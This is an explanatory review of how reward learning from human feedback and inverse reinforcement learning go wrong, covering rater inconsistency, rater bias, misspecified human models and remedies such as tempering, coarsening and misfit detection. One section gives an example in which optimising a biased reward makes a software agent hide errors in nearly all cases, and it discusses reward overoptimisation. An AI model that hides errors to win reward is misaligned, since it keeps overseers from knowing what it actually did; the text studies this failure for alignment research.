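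In PRISM, the same person's scores for two nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, the figure was 36%, but this is harder to interpret because some of the paired prompts differed in meaning. Among pairs with the same meaning, 17% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

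The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The data are also scores rather than comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They say human feedback may matter less as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers, but that it remains central to safety training.

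Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another source of bias. Raters who work under stress or read distressing material may start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and their numbers are illustrative. If 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and those raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer as a result, the overall share choosing it rises from 50% to 53%. The fitted reward then favours that answer by 0.12.

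With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.20, so such a small bias would be too small to detect. With 10,000, it is 0.02, and the learner assigns a high probability to the validating answer being better. Raters who share working conditions may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much evidence as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but a learner that ignores it will greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its results.

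### When raters are wrong about a small share of prompts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how many comparisons a learner needs if raters are systematically biased on a small share α of prompts. In one possible world, raters favour the truly better answer to these hard prompts with probability ½ + ε. In the other, the reward for the hard prompts is different, and raters favour the better answer with probability ½ − ε. Labels on all other prompts are coin tosses. Let G be the reward lost by using the policy that suits the wrong world. The theorem states that after n comparisons, any learner's worst-case expected loss is at least

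(G/4) · exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε), or roughly 8ε² when ε is small

This lower bound shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". With α = 1% and ε = 0.1, it falls to 1% of G after about 4,000 comparisons. To get around the bound, Gaikwad proposes a "calibration oracle" that flags the hard prompts, so that the developer can collect labels only for those and follow the majority. In the same example, this requires drawing about 23,000 prompts but labelling only about 230 of them. The number of prompts drawn still grows in proportion to 1/(αε²), but the number of labels grows in proportion to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on how rare the hard prompts are.

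However, the proof doesn't match the setup. Suppose answer A is better in the first world and answer B is better in the second. If raters favour the better answer 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second, they choose A 60% of the time in both. The labels look identical, so the developer can't tell the two worlds apart, however many comparisons they collect. Flagging the hard prompts doesn't help either, because the developer also needs to know whether raters tend to favour the better answer or the worse one.

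To find that out, the developer needs comparisons whose right answer is known from another source. Gaikwad suggests using independently checked comparisons to estimate the size of the bias, and these would also show its direction. The paper describes simulations to test the theory but reports no results from them.

### Damage from optimising the reward

An error in the fitted reward does no harm until a system acts on it, and the harm depends on how strongly the developer optimises. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal policy is

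π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

where π₀ is the original model and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a reward error of 0.12 raises the odds of the validating answer by 13% if λ is 1, but more than triples them if λ is 0.1.

The software agent example shows the harm this can do. Suppose that before training the agent shows errors 90% of the time, hides them 5% of the time and stops after the driver 5% of the time. Every row of the table uses the same reward, fitted to unlimited comparisons.

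| Penalty weight λ | Chance of hiding errors | Average return under the fitted reward | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 3.43 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 13% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| 1 | 29% | 4.08 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5.00 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 5.50 | 1.00 |

A heavier penalty limits the damage without making the reward more accurate. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward already predicts the raters' choices perfectly.

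Optimisation can also do damage when raters make no systematic mistakes. A reward model fitted to limited data overrates some answers by chance, and training steers the language model towards them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger reference model had begun to fall. More data reduces these chance errors, so a developer who collects more comparisons may see real improvement while any systematic errors by the raters remain.

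The net effect of more data therefore depends on which kind of error dominates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite Hall and colleagues, who found that training set size affected how much image classifiers amplified biases in their data, but that the amplification didn't steadily rise or fall as the set grew.

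## Can the machine learn the person's biases together with the reward?

A learner with a fixed model of human behaviour can adjust only the reward, so every flaw in the model becomes a flaw in the reward. Learning the person's biases from the same behaviour could remedy this, but only with further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone can't determine both the biases and the reward.

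### One habit, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, and the pair explains the policy π if

p(R) = π

They assume the learner knows the policy π in every state, so more demonstrations would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

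Suppose, to keep things simple, that the café person always goes to the near café. The table gives four explanations.

| Explanation | Reward | How the person acts on it | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for going to the near café, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest reward | Go to the near café |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for going to the near café, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest reward | Go anywhere else |
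| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Goes to the near café regardless | Anything at all |
| Impatient | 1 for the near café, 2 for the far one | Discounts too steeply | Go to the far café |

The first three explanations can be adapted to fit any policy. All four predict the same visits, so under Bayes' rule their relative odds stay the same as in the prior, however many visits the machine observes. Watching the person in new environments doesn't help either, because a planner can prescribe any behaviour in each one. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if a machine knows nothing about how rational the person is, then whatever it does, some reward remains possible under which it loses at least half of the largest possible loss.

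### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also face endless explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program for a planner and a reward becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to run one on the other. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
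2. A program for the policy becomes any of the first three explanations with a few more instructions. For the rational one, these are "give 1 point for whatever this program does and 0 for anything else" and "pick the action with the most points".
3. All three are therefore nearly as short as any explanation can be.

Penalising only complicated planners or only complicated rewards doesn't help, because the indifferent explanation has the simplest possible reward and the other two have very simple planners. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

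A separate result is that we can take the explanation a sensible person would give, reverse the sign of its reward, and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. For example, the impatient café person's behaviour also fits someone who hates both cafés, the far one most, and pursues what they hate.

Even a slightly longer explanation can be much less probable. If a learner halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit, and the two reversals take ten bits, it would favour the café person over the mirror image by about 1,000 to one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat lengths as comparable if they differ by less than some constant, which they leave to intuition. They also acknowledge that the lengths depend on the programming language, and that in some contrived languages the sensible explanation is the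 shortest. Simplicity might therefore rule out the mirror image, but only through a choice of language that cannot be tested by observing behaviour.

The argument also depends on the sensible explanation being clearly longer than the other three, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They point out that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and that a full account of human bias would have to include thousands of such details. This alone is weak support, because the policy already contains these details. Their better argument is that labelling something a bias takes extra information. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which answer to a classic puzzle in decision theory is rational, sometimes changing their minds when they hear an argument. But if judgements vary this much, there may be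 no single right explanation for a machine to find.

The argument may also prove too much. We could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that dictates every event and needs no starting conditions. The shortest program for such a law would probably contain the real laws and starting conditions, and run them. Likewise, the shortest program for a person's policy may well contain something like their real reward. A learner that could inspect the program might find that reward inside the planner, but it would still need a way to recognise it.

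### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann consider this kind of evidence in a poker example. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob is betting confidently. She may call because she wants to win money and judges from the odds that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may call because she reads Bob's confidence as a sign of a winning hand and wants him to win, since she hopes to seduce him. Her choice is the same in both cases, but she works out her chance of winning from the cards in the first and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

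Someone who could read the calculation could tell the two apart if they knew which quantity stood for the cards and which for Bob. Variable names may show this in a computer program, but a brain has no such labels. In a comment on a post by Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes guesses that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off it. The same goes for a large neural network trained to predict human choices. The theorem holds even if the learner's predictions are perfect, so a more accurate network doesn't get around it.

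People often agree about what other people want and where those people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable way of pursuing one. The practical question is which assumptions a machine needs, and how badly it goes wrong when they are false.

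### What makes impatience a bias?

Some biases make a person's behaviour inconsistent. Suppose a near café is worth 1 to someone and a far café is worth 2, but they divide the value of a café d steps away by 1 + 2d, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. Five steps before a corner, they value the near café at 0.08 and the far one at 0.12, so they set out for the far one. At the corner, the near café is one step away and the far one is three. They now value the near café at 0.33 and the far one at 0.29, so they change their mind.

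It doesn't show which side of the conflict is right. We may feel that the plan made at a distance reflects what the person really wants and that the choice at the corner is a lapse. But someone else could say that the person knows better at the corner, where they can smell the coffee.

In the original café example, the person's choices don't even conflict, because someone who discounts at a constant rate prefers the near café from any distance. Their impatience is a mistake only because it goes against their considered view.

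Steinhardt and Evans give a harder case, in which Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. Yet most people wouldn't want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. They would base this judgement on knowledge about addiction that isn't in the record of Bob's choices.

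Steinhardt and Evans discuss a proposal to trust the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. The café assistant could then ask the person to think it over, and it might learn that they endorse a discount factor of 0.95. But an answer is still behaviour, and the anti-rational explanation can account for it as easily as for a visit. The assistant therefore has to assume that careful answers are closer to the truth. That seems fair for cafés, but people's accounts of their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

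### Better predictions, worse values

Steinhardt and Evans warn against relying on predictive accuracy to find the sensible explanation when behaviour alone can't identify the reward. In practice, data is limited and every model is a little wrong, so a worse explanation can predict better. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but small errors elsewhere in it can easily make it wrong on more than one day in a hundred.

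Suppose the first learner gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.99 on each boring day and 0.01 on the last day. The second learner knows the goal but has a less precise model of the person's behaviour, so it gives the actual choice a probability of 0.94 every day. The first learner's explanation, that the person enjoys boring tasks, makes the 100-day record about 1.8 times as likely as the second learner's does. After ten such projects, the odds in favour of the first explanation are about 350 to one. If a shortcut to the goal then becomes available, the first learner will expect the person to ignore it.

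Steinhardt and Evans expect the objection that someone who really understands a goal will also predict the details better, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. They reply that language researchers once expected grammar to improve prediction in the same way. Models built on the tree structure of sentences predicted the next word no better than models that ignored it, because the structure mattered only in uncommon cases. As one remedy, they suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, like the one for day 100, but the developer then has to know which predictions those are.

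### Choosing from a list of biases

The most direct way to learn biases is to give the machine a list of them and have it infer which ones the person has. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* did this in 2015 for people choosing where to eat in a small grid of streets. The learner used Bayes' rule to infer five things about a person together: how much they liked each restaurant, which ones they thought were open, how strongly they discounted delay, how random their choices were, and whether they foresaw their own temptations. It gave every value in a fixed range the same prior probability.

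In one test, the person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, they took a long detour that avoided passing the doughnut shop. A learner without time inconsistency concluded that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The full learner, which included time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because someone who avoids a temptation probably prefers something else. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

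Those margins are narrow, and 27 people out of 50 is close to an even split. The learner matched people more clearly when both had to explain a single trip. If a noodle shop on the route was closed, for instance, both often inferred that the walker had wanted noodles and hadn't known it was closed. The learner's three highest-ranked explanations were also the three that people gave most often. This shows that the learner shares people's assumptions about other people, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs. But the experiment compared the learner only with human opinion, so it couldn't detect a mistake that people and the learner both make.

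A longer list of possible biases can also stop a learner from becoming confident too early. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work takes effort, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. She puts it off until the last possible day. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes grows more confident with every day she waits, and after six days it is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, it attributes most of her behaviour to random mistakes and returns to roughly its original estimate. A learner whose list includes hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

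This approach assumes that the person's real bias is on the list, or close to something on it. *Human irrationality* found that knowing only the type of bias can help a lot. But if the real cause is missing, the learner will fit the behaviour using whatever is on the list. Suppose Alice is waiting for a co-author's data. A learner whose model includes procrastination but not the co-author may infer that she is severely impatient, and every further day of waiting will seem to confirm it.

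### Practising on tasks with a known reward

A developer who doesn't want to list possible biases can first watch people do tasks where the reward is known, learn how they plan, and use this to infer the reward in other tasks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this method to learn people's false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. They assumed that people act almost optimally given those beliefs. In the maximum causal entropy model, this means replacing the real probability of each next state with the probability the person believes it has. The learner then searches for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable. It needs to see tasks with several different targets, so that one set of beliefs has to explain all the behaviour. With a single target, it could explain anything the person does by supposing they think every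 action leads straight there.

In a simulated grid, a learner that first inferred the person's beliefs could recover accurate rewards, while a standard learner that assumed those beliefs were correct could not. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their own method can in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the right beliefs is then usually too difficult.

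They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players crashed often, and the method inferred that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. An assistance program then estimated where each player expected the craft to go and steered it there. With this help, players landed more often, and their agreement that the system carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

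This is good evidence that the learned beliefs were useful for steering. It is weaker evidence about rewards, because the experiment with people didn't infer any. It also doesn't show that the players misunderstood the physics, since someone who understood the game perfectly but had slow reactions might also look like someone playing a slower game. The assistant would help both kinds of player, but a learner that used the estimate to infer what people want in an unhurried task would make mistakes about those who only had slow reactions.

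*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* went further in 2019 and tried to learn the whole planner without specifying the kind of bias in advance. The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and returned a policy. The researchers simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids. Six were noise-free: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these.

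All the learners assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid. One learner trained its planner on 7,000 grids with known rewards and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. A second, which had no known rewards, started with a planner trained to imitate a perfect one and then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six demonstrators.

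| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on grids with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted with the rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Network adjusted with the rewards from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning formula, with no network | 96% | 48% |

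Learning the planner was the safest choice when the kind of demonstrator was unknown, but it rarely beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by much. The gains were largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where known rewards raised the score from 77% or less to over 98%. The paper concludes that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but its figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. For most noisy demonstrators, both learned planners beat the exact formula, often by a wide margin.

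The learner in the fifth row did not assume that people are nearly optimal. It earned almost nothing, with the same score for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with what they wanted. Yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the learner that started near optimal and 26% for the exact formula. High accuracy is difficult here because several actions are often equally good. The exact formula earned 98% of the maximum reward from that demonstrator, so a developer who chose between these learners by their predictions would have rejected it in favour of one whose rewards were useless.

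Real people may well break the assumption that planning is the same in every task, since they have different habits for driving, shopping and saving. A learner that had studied someone's driving would then correct for the wrong biases when it inferred what they want from a pension. Known rewards are also harder to find outside a laboratory. A researcher can tell a player where to land, but claiming to know what people want when they choose a career already involves a normative assumption.

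### Assuming that people are nearly right

The other approach to working without known rewards is to assume that people make few mistakes of some particular kind. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a demonstrator's reward and beliefs about the world together, by maximising

log probability of the actions + λ · log probability of what really happened, under the demonstrator's beliefs

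The number λ sets how strongly the learner assumes these beliefs are accurate. Without the second term, the learner can't distinguish someone who values a place highly from someone who is too optimistic about getting there.

The effect appears on a five-by-five grid where the demonstrator walked from one corner to the opposite one, which held the only reward. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the learner placed most of the reward in or next to the correct corner. With λ at 0.001, it spread the reward over squares much further away and inferred that the demonstrator believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. The learner had 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each, so a lack of data was probably not the main problem.

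In tests with simulated robots that run, hop and walk, Wei and colleagues' method got the best results in six of nine settings. But they measured how well the robots moved, not whether the learned rewards were correct, and they leave biased human demonstrators to future work. A high λ strongly assumes that people's beliefs are accurate, so when a driver takes a detour because he wrongly thinks the bridge is shut, the learner infers that he knows it is open and prefers the detour. With a low λ, the learner can attribute false beliefs to drivers who have none.

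Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume instead that people are consistent. In their example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann-rational model treats each day as a fresh choice, so if it knows that the person wants a short walk, it still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

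P(π) ∝ exp(β · expected return of π)

The person probably has a good policy but may have a slightly bad one, in which case they will keep following it. After four days, the model predicts route A.

They tested this on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted players' next moves no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them almost as well as a network trained on many other people's games, using data from only the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

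The reward was known throughout, because everyone was trying to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that better predictions will lead to better reward inference but leave this to later work. When the reward is unknown, walking by route A every day could be a habit, or the person might like the scenery. Suppose the learner considers two rewards equally likely at first, one that makes route A better by 1 unit because of the scenery and one that makes it worse by 1 unit. With β = 1, a learner that treats each day as a fresh choice multiplies the odds in favour of scenery by 2.7 every day, so after 20 days they are nearly 500 million to one. If the person picks a route once and keeps to it, and is 2.7 times as likely to pick the better one, the odds should stay at 2.7 to one however long the learner watches. A learner that allows for habit therefore still leans towards scenery but avoids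 becoming certain of the wrong reward.

This protection depends on people being consistent and close to optimal. If someone actually chooses afresh each morning, the learner will discard good evidence about what they like. If they are far from optimal, Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that neither model may work well.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change by letting β differ from state to state, so that a driver can be careful at one junction and careless at the next. This would describe the inattentive driver better than a single β does. But a learner that can set β freely at every junction can't tell a careless driver from one who doesn't mind which road they take. It needs a further assumption, for example that drivers are equally careful at similar junctions.

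## Can the learner notice the problem or limit its own confidence?

A learner can, to some extent, notice the problem and limit its confidence without knowing what is wrong with its human model. The café example is a hard case because a wrong reward predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. The person has a discount factor of 0.6, values the far café at 2 and picks the near one on 70% of visits. A second customer, who has the discount factor of 0.95 that the assistant assumes and values the far café at only 0.91, would also pick the near café on 70% of visits, and for them the near café is the better choice. An assistant that starts with the same beliefs about both people and sees only these visits will take both to the same café, so it will be wrong about one of them.

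The remedies below are to give the data less weight, look for behaviour that no reward explains, prepare for several models of human behaviour at once, or collect different data. Only the last makes it possible to tell these two people apart.

### Giving the data less weight

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

P(reward | data) ∝ P(reward) × P(data | reward)^η

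Tempering with η = 1 is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the learner learns nothing. In between, each demonstration counts as a fraction η of one. Tempering slows learning but, unlike lowering β, leaves the best-fitting value of the far café at 0.91.

A constant η therefore only delays the wrong conclusion. An assistant that starts 99% sure of the true value needs 6.11 nats of contrary evidence before it switches to the near café. Three average visits supply that much without tempering, but it takes about 30 with η = 0.1. After 1,000 visits with η = 0.1, the assistant is as sure of 0.91 as it would be after 100 without tempering.

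Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, let the power fall as the data grow. They suppose that some ideal data follow the model exactly, and that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version. The learner then updates on the fact that the ideal data lie somewhere near the recorded data, instead of treating the two as identical. If "near" means a small KL divergence, whose size the learner knows only roughly, the result is approximately tempering with

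η = a / (a + n)

where n is the number of demonstrations. Together they count as n·a/(a + n) demonstrations, which is always less than a.

In their simplest example, a team wants to know whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time, but recording errors have shifted the observed rate to 51%. With enough data, ordinary updating makes the team certain that the true rate isn't 50%. If the team expects errors of about two percentage points, the recommended cap is a = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. With this cap, the coarsened posterior keeps a high probability on 50% at an observed rate of 51%, however long the experiment runs, but rejects 50% if the observed rate is 56%.

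The café example needs a much lower cap. Suppose two people both value the far café at 2. The first is the impatient person, and the assistant starts out 99% sure of their true value. The second is reliable, meaning they act on 0.95 as the assistant assumes, but the assistant starts out 99% sure that they value the far café at 0.91. The table shows the probability the assistant gives to the true value after a very long record. If this probability is above 18%, the assistant picks the far café, which is right for both people.

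| Cap a | Impatient person, good prior | Reliable person, bad prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 3% |
| 2 | 61% | 8% |
| 3 | 16% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 69% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 99.8% |

A cap low enough to protect the impatient person also stops the assistant from learning what the reliable one likes. Only a cap between about 2.86 and 2.94 leads to the right café in both cases, and nobody could choose a cap in that range without already knowing the answer. A low cap keeps the assistant close to its prior, which helps only if the prior was good.

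Miller and Dunson's rule for choosing the cap is to set 1/a to the expected divergence between the ideal and the recorded data. For a reward learner, this is the divergence between the person's behaviour and what the model predicts for the true reward. If the developer gets this number right, a long record gives any wrong reward an average advantage over the true one of at most

a × KL(real ‖ true reward) = 1 nat

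which multiplies its odds by at most 2.7. That is a strong guarantee, but the developer can't measure the divergence without knowing the true reward. For someone who acts on a discount factor of 0.90, the rule gives a cap of 46 demonstrations. For the impatient person it gives 0.48, so the assistant may learn less from a lifetime of visits than it would normally learn from one.

The method is better suited to small errors. In a simulation by Miller and Dunson, the outcome was a slightly curved function of one input, while the model assumed straight lines and included four irrelevant inputs correlated with the first. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary 95% intervals were far from the truth for three of the six coefficients. The coarsened intervals contained the truth for all six, although one was much wider than necessary. Miller and Dunson used the true curve to choose a cap of 50, but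 a developer wouldn't know the true curve.

*Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) describes a related method that gives individual observations different weights instead of discounting them all equally. This makes sense if a few observations are bad and the rest are sound. In the café example, about two thirds of the total weight would have to move from near visits to far ones for the true value to fit, whereas 0.91 fits the record without any re-weighting.

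### Letting the data choose the weight

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, choose η from the data with an algorithm called SafeBayes. It tries a series of values from 1 downwards and goes through the record in order for each. Before each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones and scores how well single hypotheses drawn from that posterior predict what comes next. It then selects the η with the lowest total:

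total(η) = Σ average of [ −log P(observation i | θ) ], with θ drawn from the tempered posterior after i − 1 observations

SafeBayes scores each hypothesis's predictions separately, whereas an ordinary Bayesian forecast would average the predictions before taking the logarithm. Hypotheses that each predict badly can predict well when averaged, so scoring them separately penalises a posterior that is spread over hypotheses that disagree. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η using the ordinary forecast instead, the predictions were still poor.

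They tested SafeBayes on simulated data in which only four inputs affected the outcome, while the learner considered models with up to 50 or 100. The learner assumed that all observations were equally noisy, but half had no noise, with every input and the outcome equal to zero, and the other half were noisier than average. The noiseless points lay exactly on the correct line, yet they led ordinary Bayesian updating to favour models that were far too complex. Over the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50.

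SafeBayes needed about twice as much data with the wrong model as with a correct one, which is reasonable when half the observations carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes usually did slightly worse than ordinary updating. In one set of follow-up tests, it chose an η of ½ or ¼ when 1 would have been right, but this added only a little error.

A reward learner might benefit in the same way if it has many features and the person is careful at some junctions and careless at others. But in these experiments the best-fitting hypothesis was also the true relationship, and SafeBayes helped the learner reach it sooner. In the café, the best-fitting value is wrong. Lowering η would keep more probability on the true value of 2, which predicts the visits badly, so the total would go up. On a typical record, SafeBayes therefore selects η = 1 and leaves the assistant as overconfident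 as before.

### Input that no reward explains

A person who wants a robot to carry a cup close to the table may push its arm downwards. If the robot's reward function has no feature for the distance to the table, no setting of its weights explains the push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect such cases by estimating β together with the reward:

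P(reward, β | input) ∝ P(input | reward, β) × P(reward, β)

If the most probable β is low under every reward, the robot may have misunderstood the person, so it can stop and ask, or ignore the input. At β = 0, all inputs are equally likely under every reward, so the robot's beliefs about the reward don't change. Estimating one β for a whole dataset, by contrast, only adjusts for how noisy a person is overall. The method restricts the reward weights to a total length of 1, since otherwise the learner could offset a lower β with larger rewards.

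Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward model used three features: movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct reward. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the features did not include, the posterior spread across all the rewards, at the lowest values of β.

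The warning failed when people started from a different position. Some people who steered the cup away from themselves now also steered it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. Pooling the demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence because other people passed close to the laptop. If everyone had steered away from it, more demonstrations would have strengthened the mistake.

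The method also raised false alarms. When people tried to keep the cup near the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's reward was highest for lowering it at once and keeping it low. The method therefore treated a single demonstration as poor evidence for this feature, even though the robot already had it. With all twelve demonstrations, the robot found the right reward.

For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate, based on how efficient the push was:

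estimated β = k / ( 2λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) )

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to get lower, the estimated β is small and the robot learns little from the change in height.

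In a user study with another twelve people, this reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly from that of a robot that learned fully from every push. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they were not significantly more likely to say that the robot understood what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction doesn't learn why the person made it. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a more flexible reward function makes misfit harder to detect, because some version of it is more likely to fit the input.

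In the café example, this method does not detect the problem. If the assistant estimates β together with the value of the far café, it can find a value that fits the demonstrations perfectly for every β, for example 0.13 at β = 1, 0.91 at β = 5 and 1.09 at β = 50. All of these values are too low to justify the longer walk.

A predictive check is a more general test, in which the learner simulates data from its fitted model and compares them with the real data on some chosen measure. After 100 visits, the café assistant would simulate about 70 near visits, give or take five, and it would have seen about 70, so the check would find no problem on that measure. It could still find one by counting switches between cafés. If the person chooses a café on Monday and repeats that choice until Friday, the real record contains about eight switches, whereas the fitted model predicts about 42. The assistant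 would discover that it had counted each decision five times, but correcting for this wouldn't change its estimate of 0.91.

### Preparing for more than one model

The assistant could also admit that it doesn't know how impatient the person is. Suppose it considers every discount factor d from 0.6 to 0.95 for the person's choices, but still judges outcomes by 0.95. For each d, the value that explains the visits is

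v = (d − 0.168) / d³

This gives a range from 0.91 to 2, the same kind of answer that Barseghyan and colleagues gave for insurance choices. More visits to these two cafés won't narrow the range. It doesn't overstate what the assistant knows, but the assistant still has to pick a café.

Two cautious decision rules lead to opposite choices. By the person's considered standard, the near café is worth 0.95 and the far one between 0.78 and 1.71. If the assistant picks the option with the best worst case, it goes to the near café, since 0.95 is more than 0.78. This is wrong for the impatient person. If it instead minimises the largest possible regret, it goes to the far café, since choosing the near one could lose up to 0.76 and choosing the far one at most 0.17. That is right for the impatient person, but the lukewarm customer, whom the original model described correctly, now loses 0.17 on every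 visit.

Researchers have developed worst-case methods mainly for mistakes about how the environment works. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) considers a learner whose environment responds to actions differently from the expert's. It proposes a robust version of maximum causal entropy IRL, which performed better under this mismatch than the standard method in experiments with linear and non-linear rewards.

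The joint estimate of rewards and beliefs by Wei and colleagues has a similar effect if the learner strongly trusts the expert's knowledge of the world. The learner looks for a reward that favours the recorded behaviour, while adjusting its model of the world so that its own plans turn out badly wherever the data don't contradict this. A taxi learner would treat a street that no recorded driver had used as probably bad. This helps it avoid imaginary short cuts, but it also misses some real ones.

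Wei and colleagues also bound how far the learner's performance can differ from the expert's:

gap ≤ ε₁/(1 − γ) + γ·(C + 1)·R·√(2ε₂) / (1 − γ)²

Here ε₁ measures how badly the learner predicts the expert's actions, ε₂ is the KL divergence between the real environment and the learner's map, C limits how differently the two behave, and R limits the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.95, the bound is uninformative unless ε₂ is below about 0.0014 nats, even if everything else is perfect. It also compares the learner with the expert rather than with what the expert wants, so a learner that copies the impatient person's bad habits would satisfy it.

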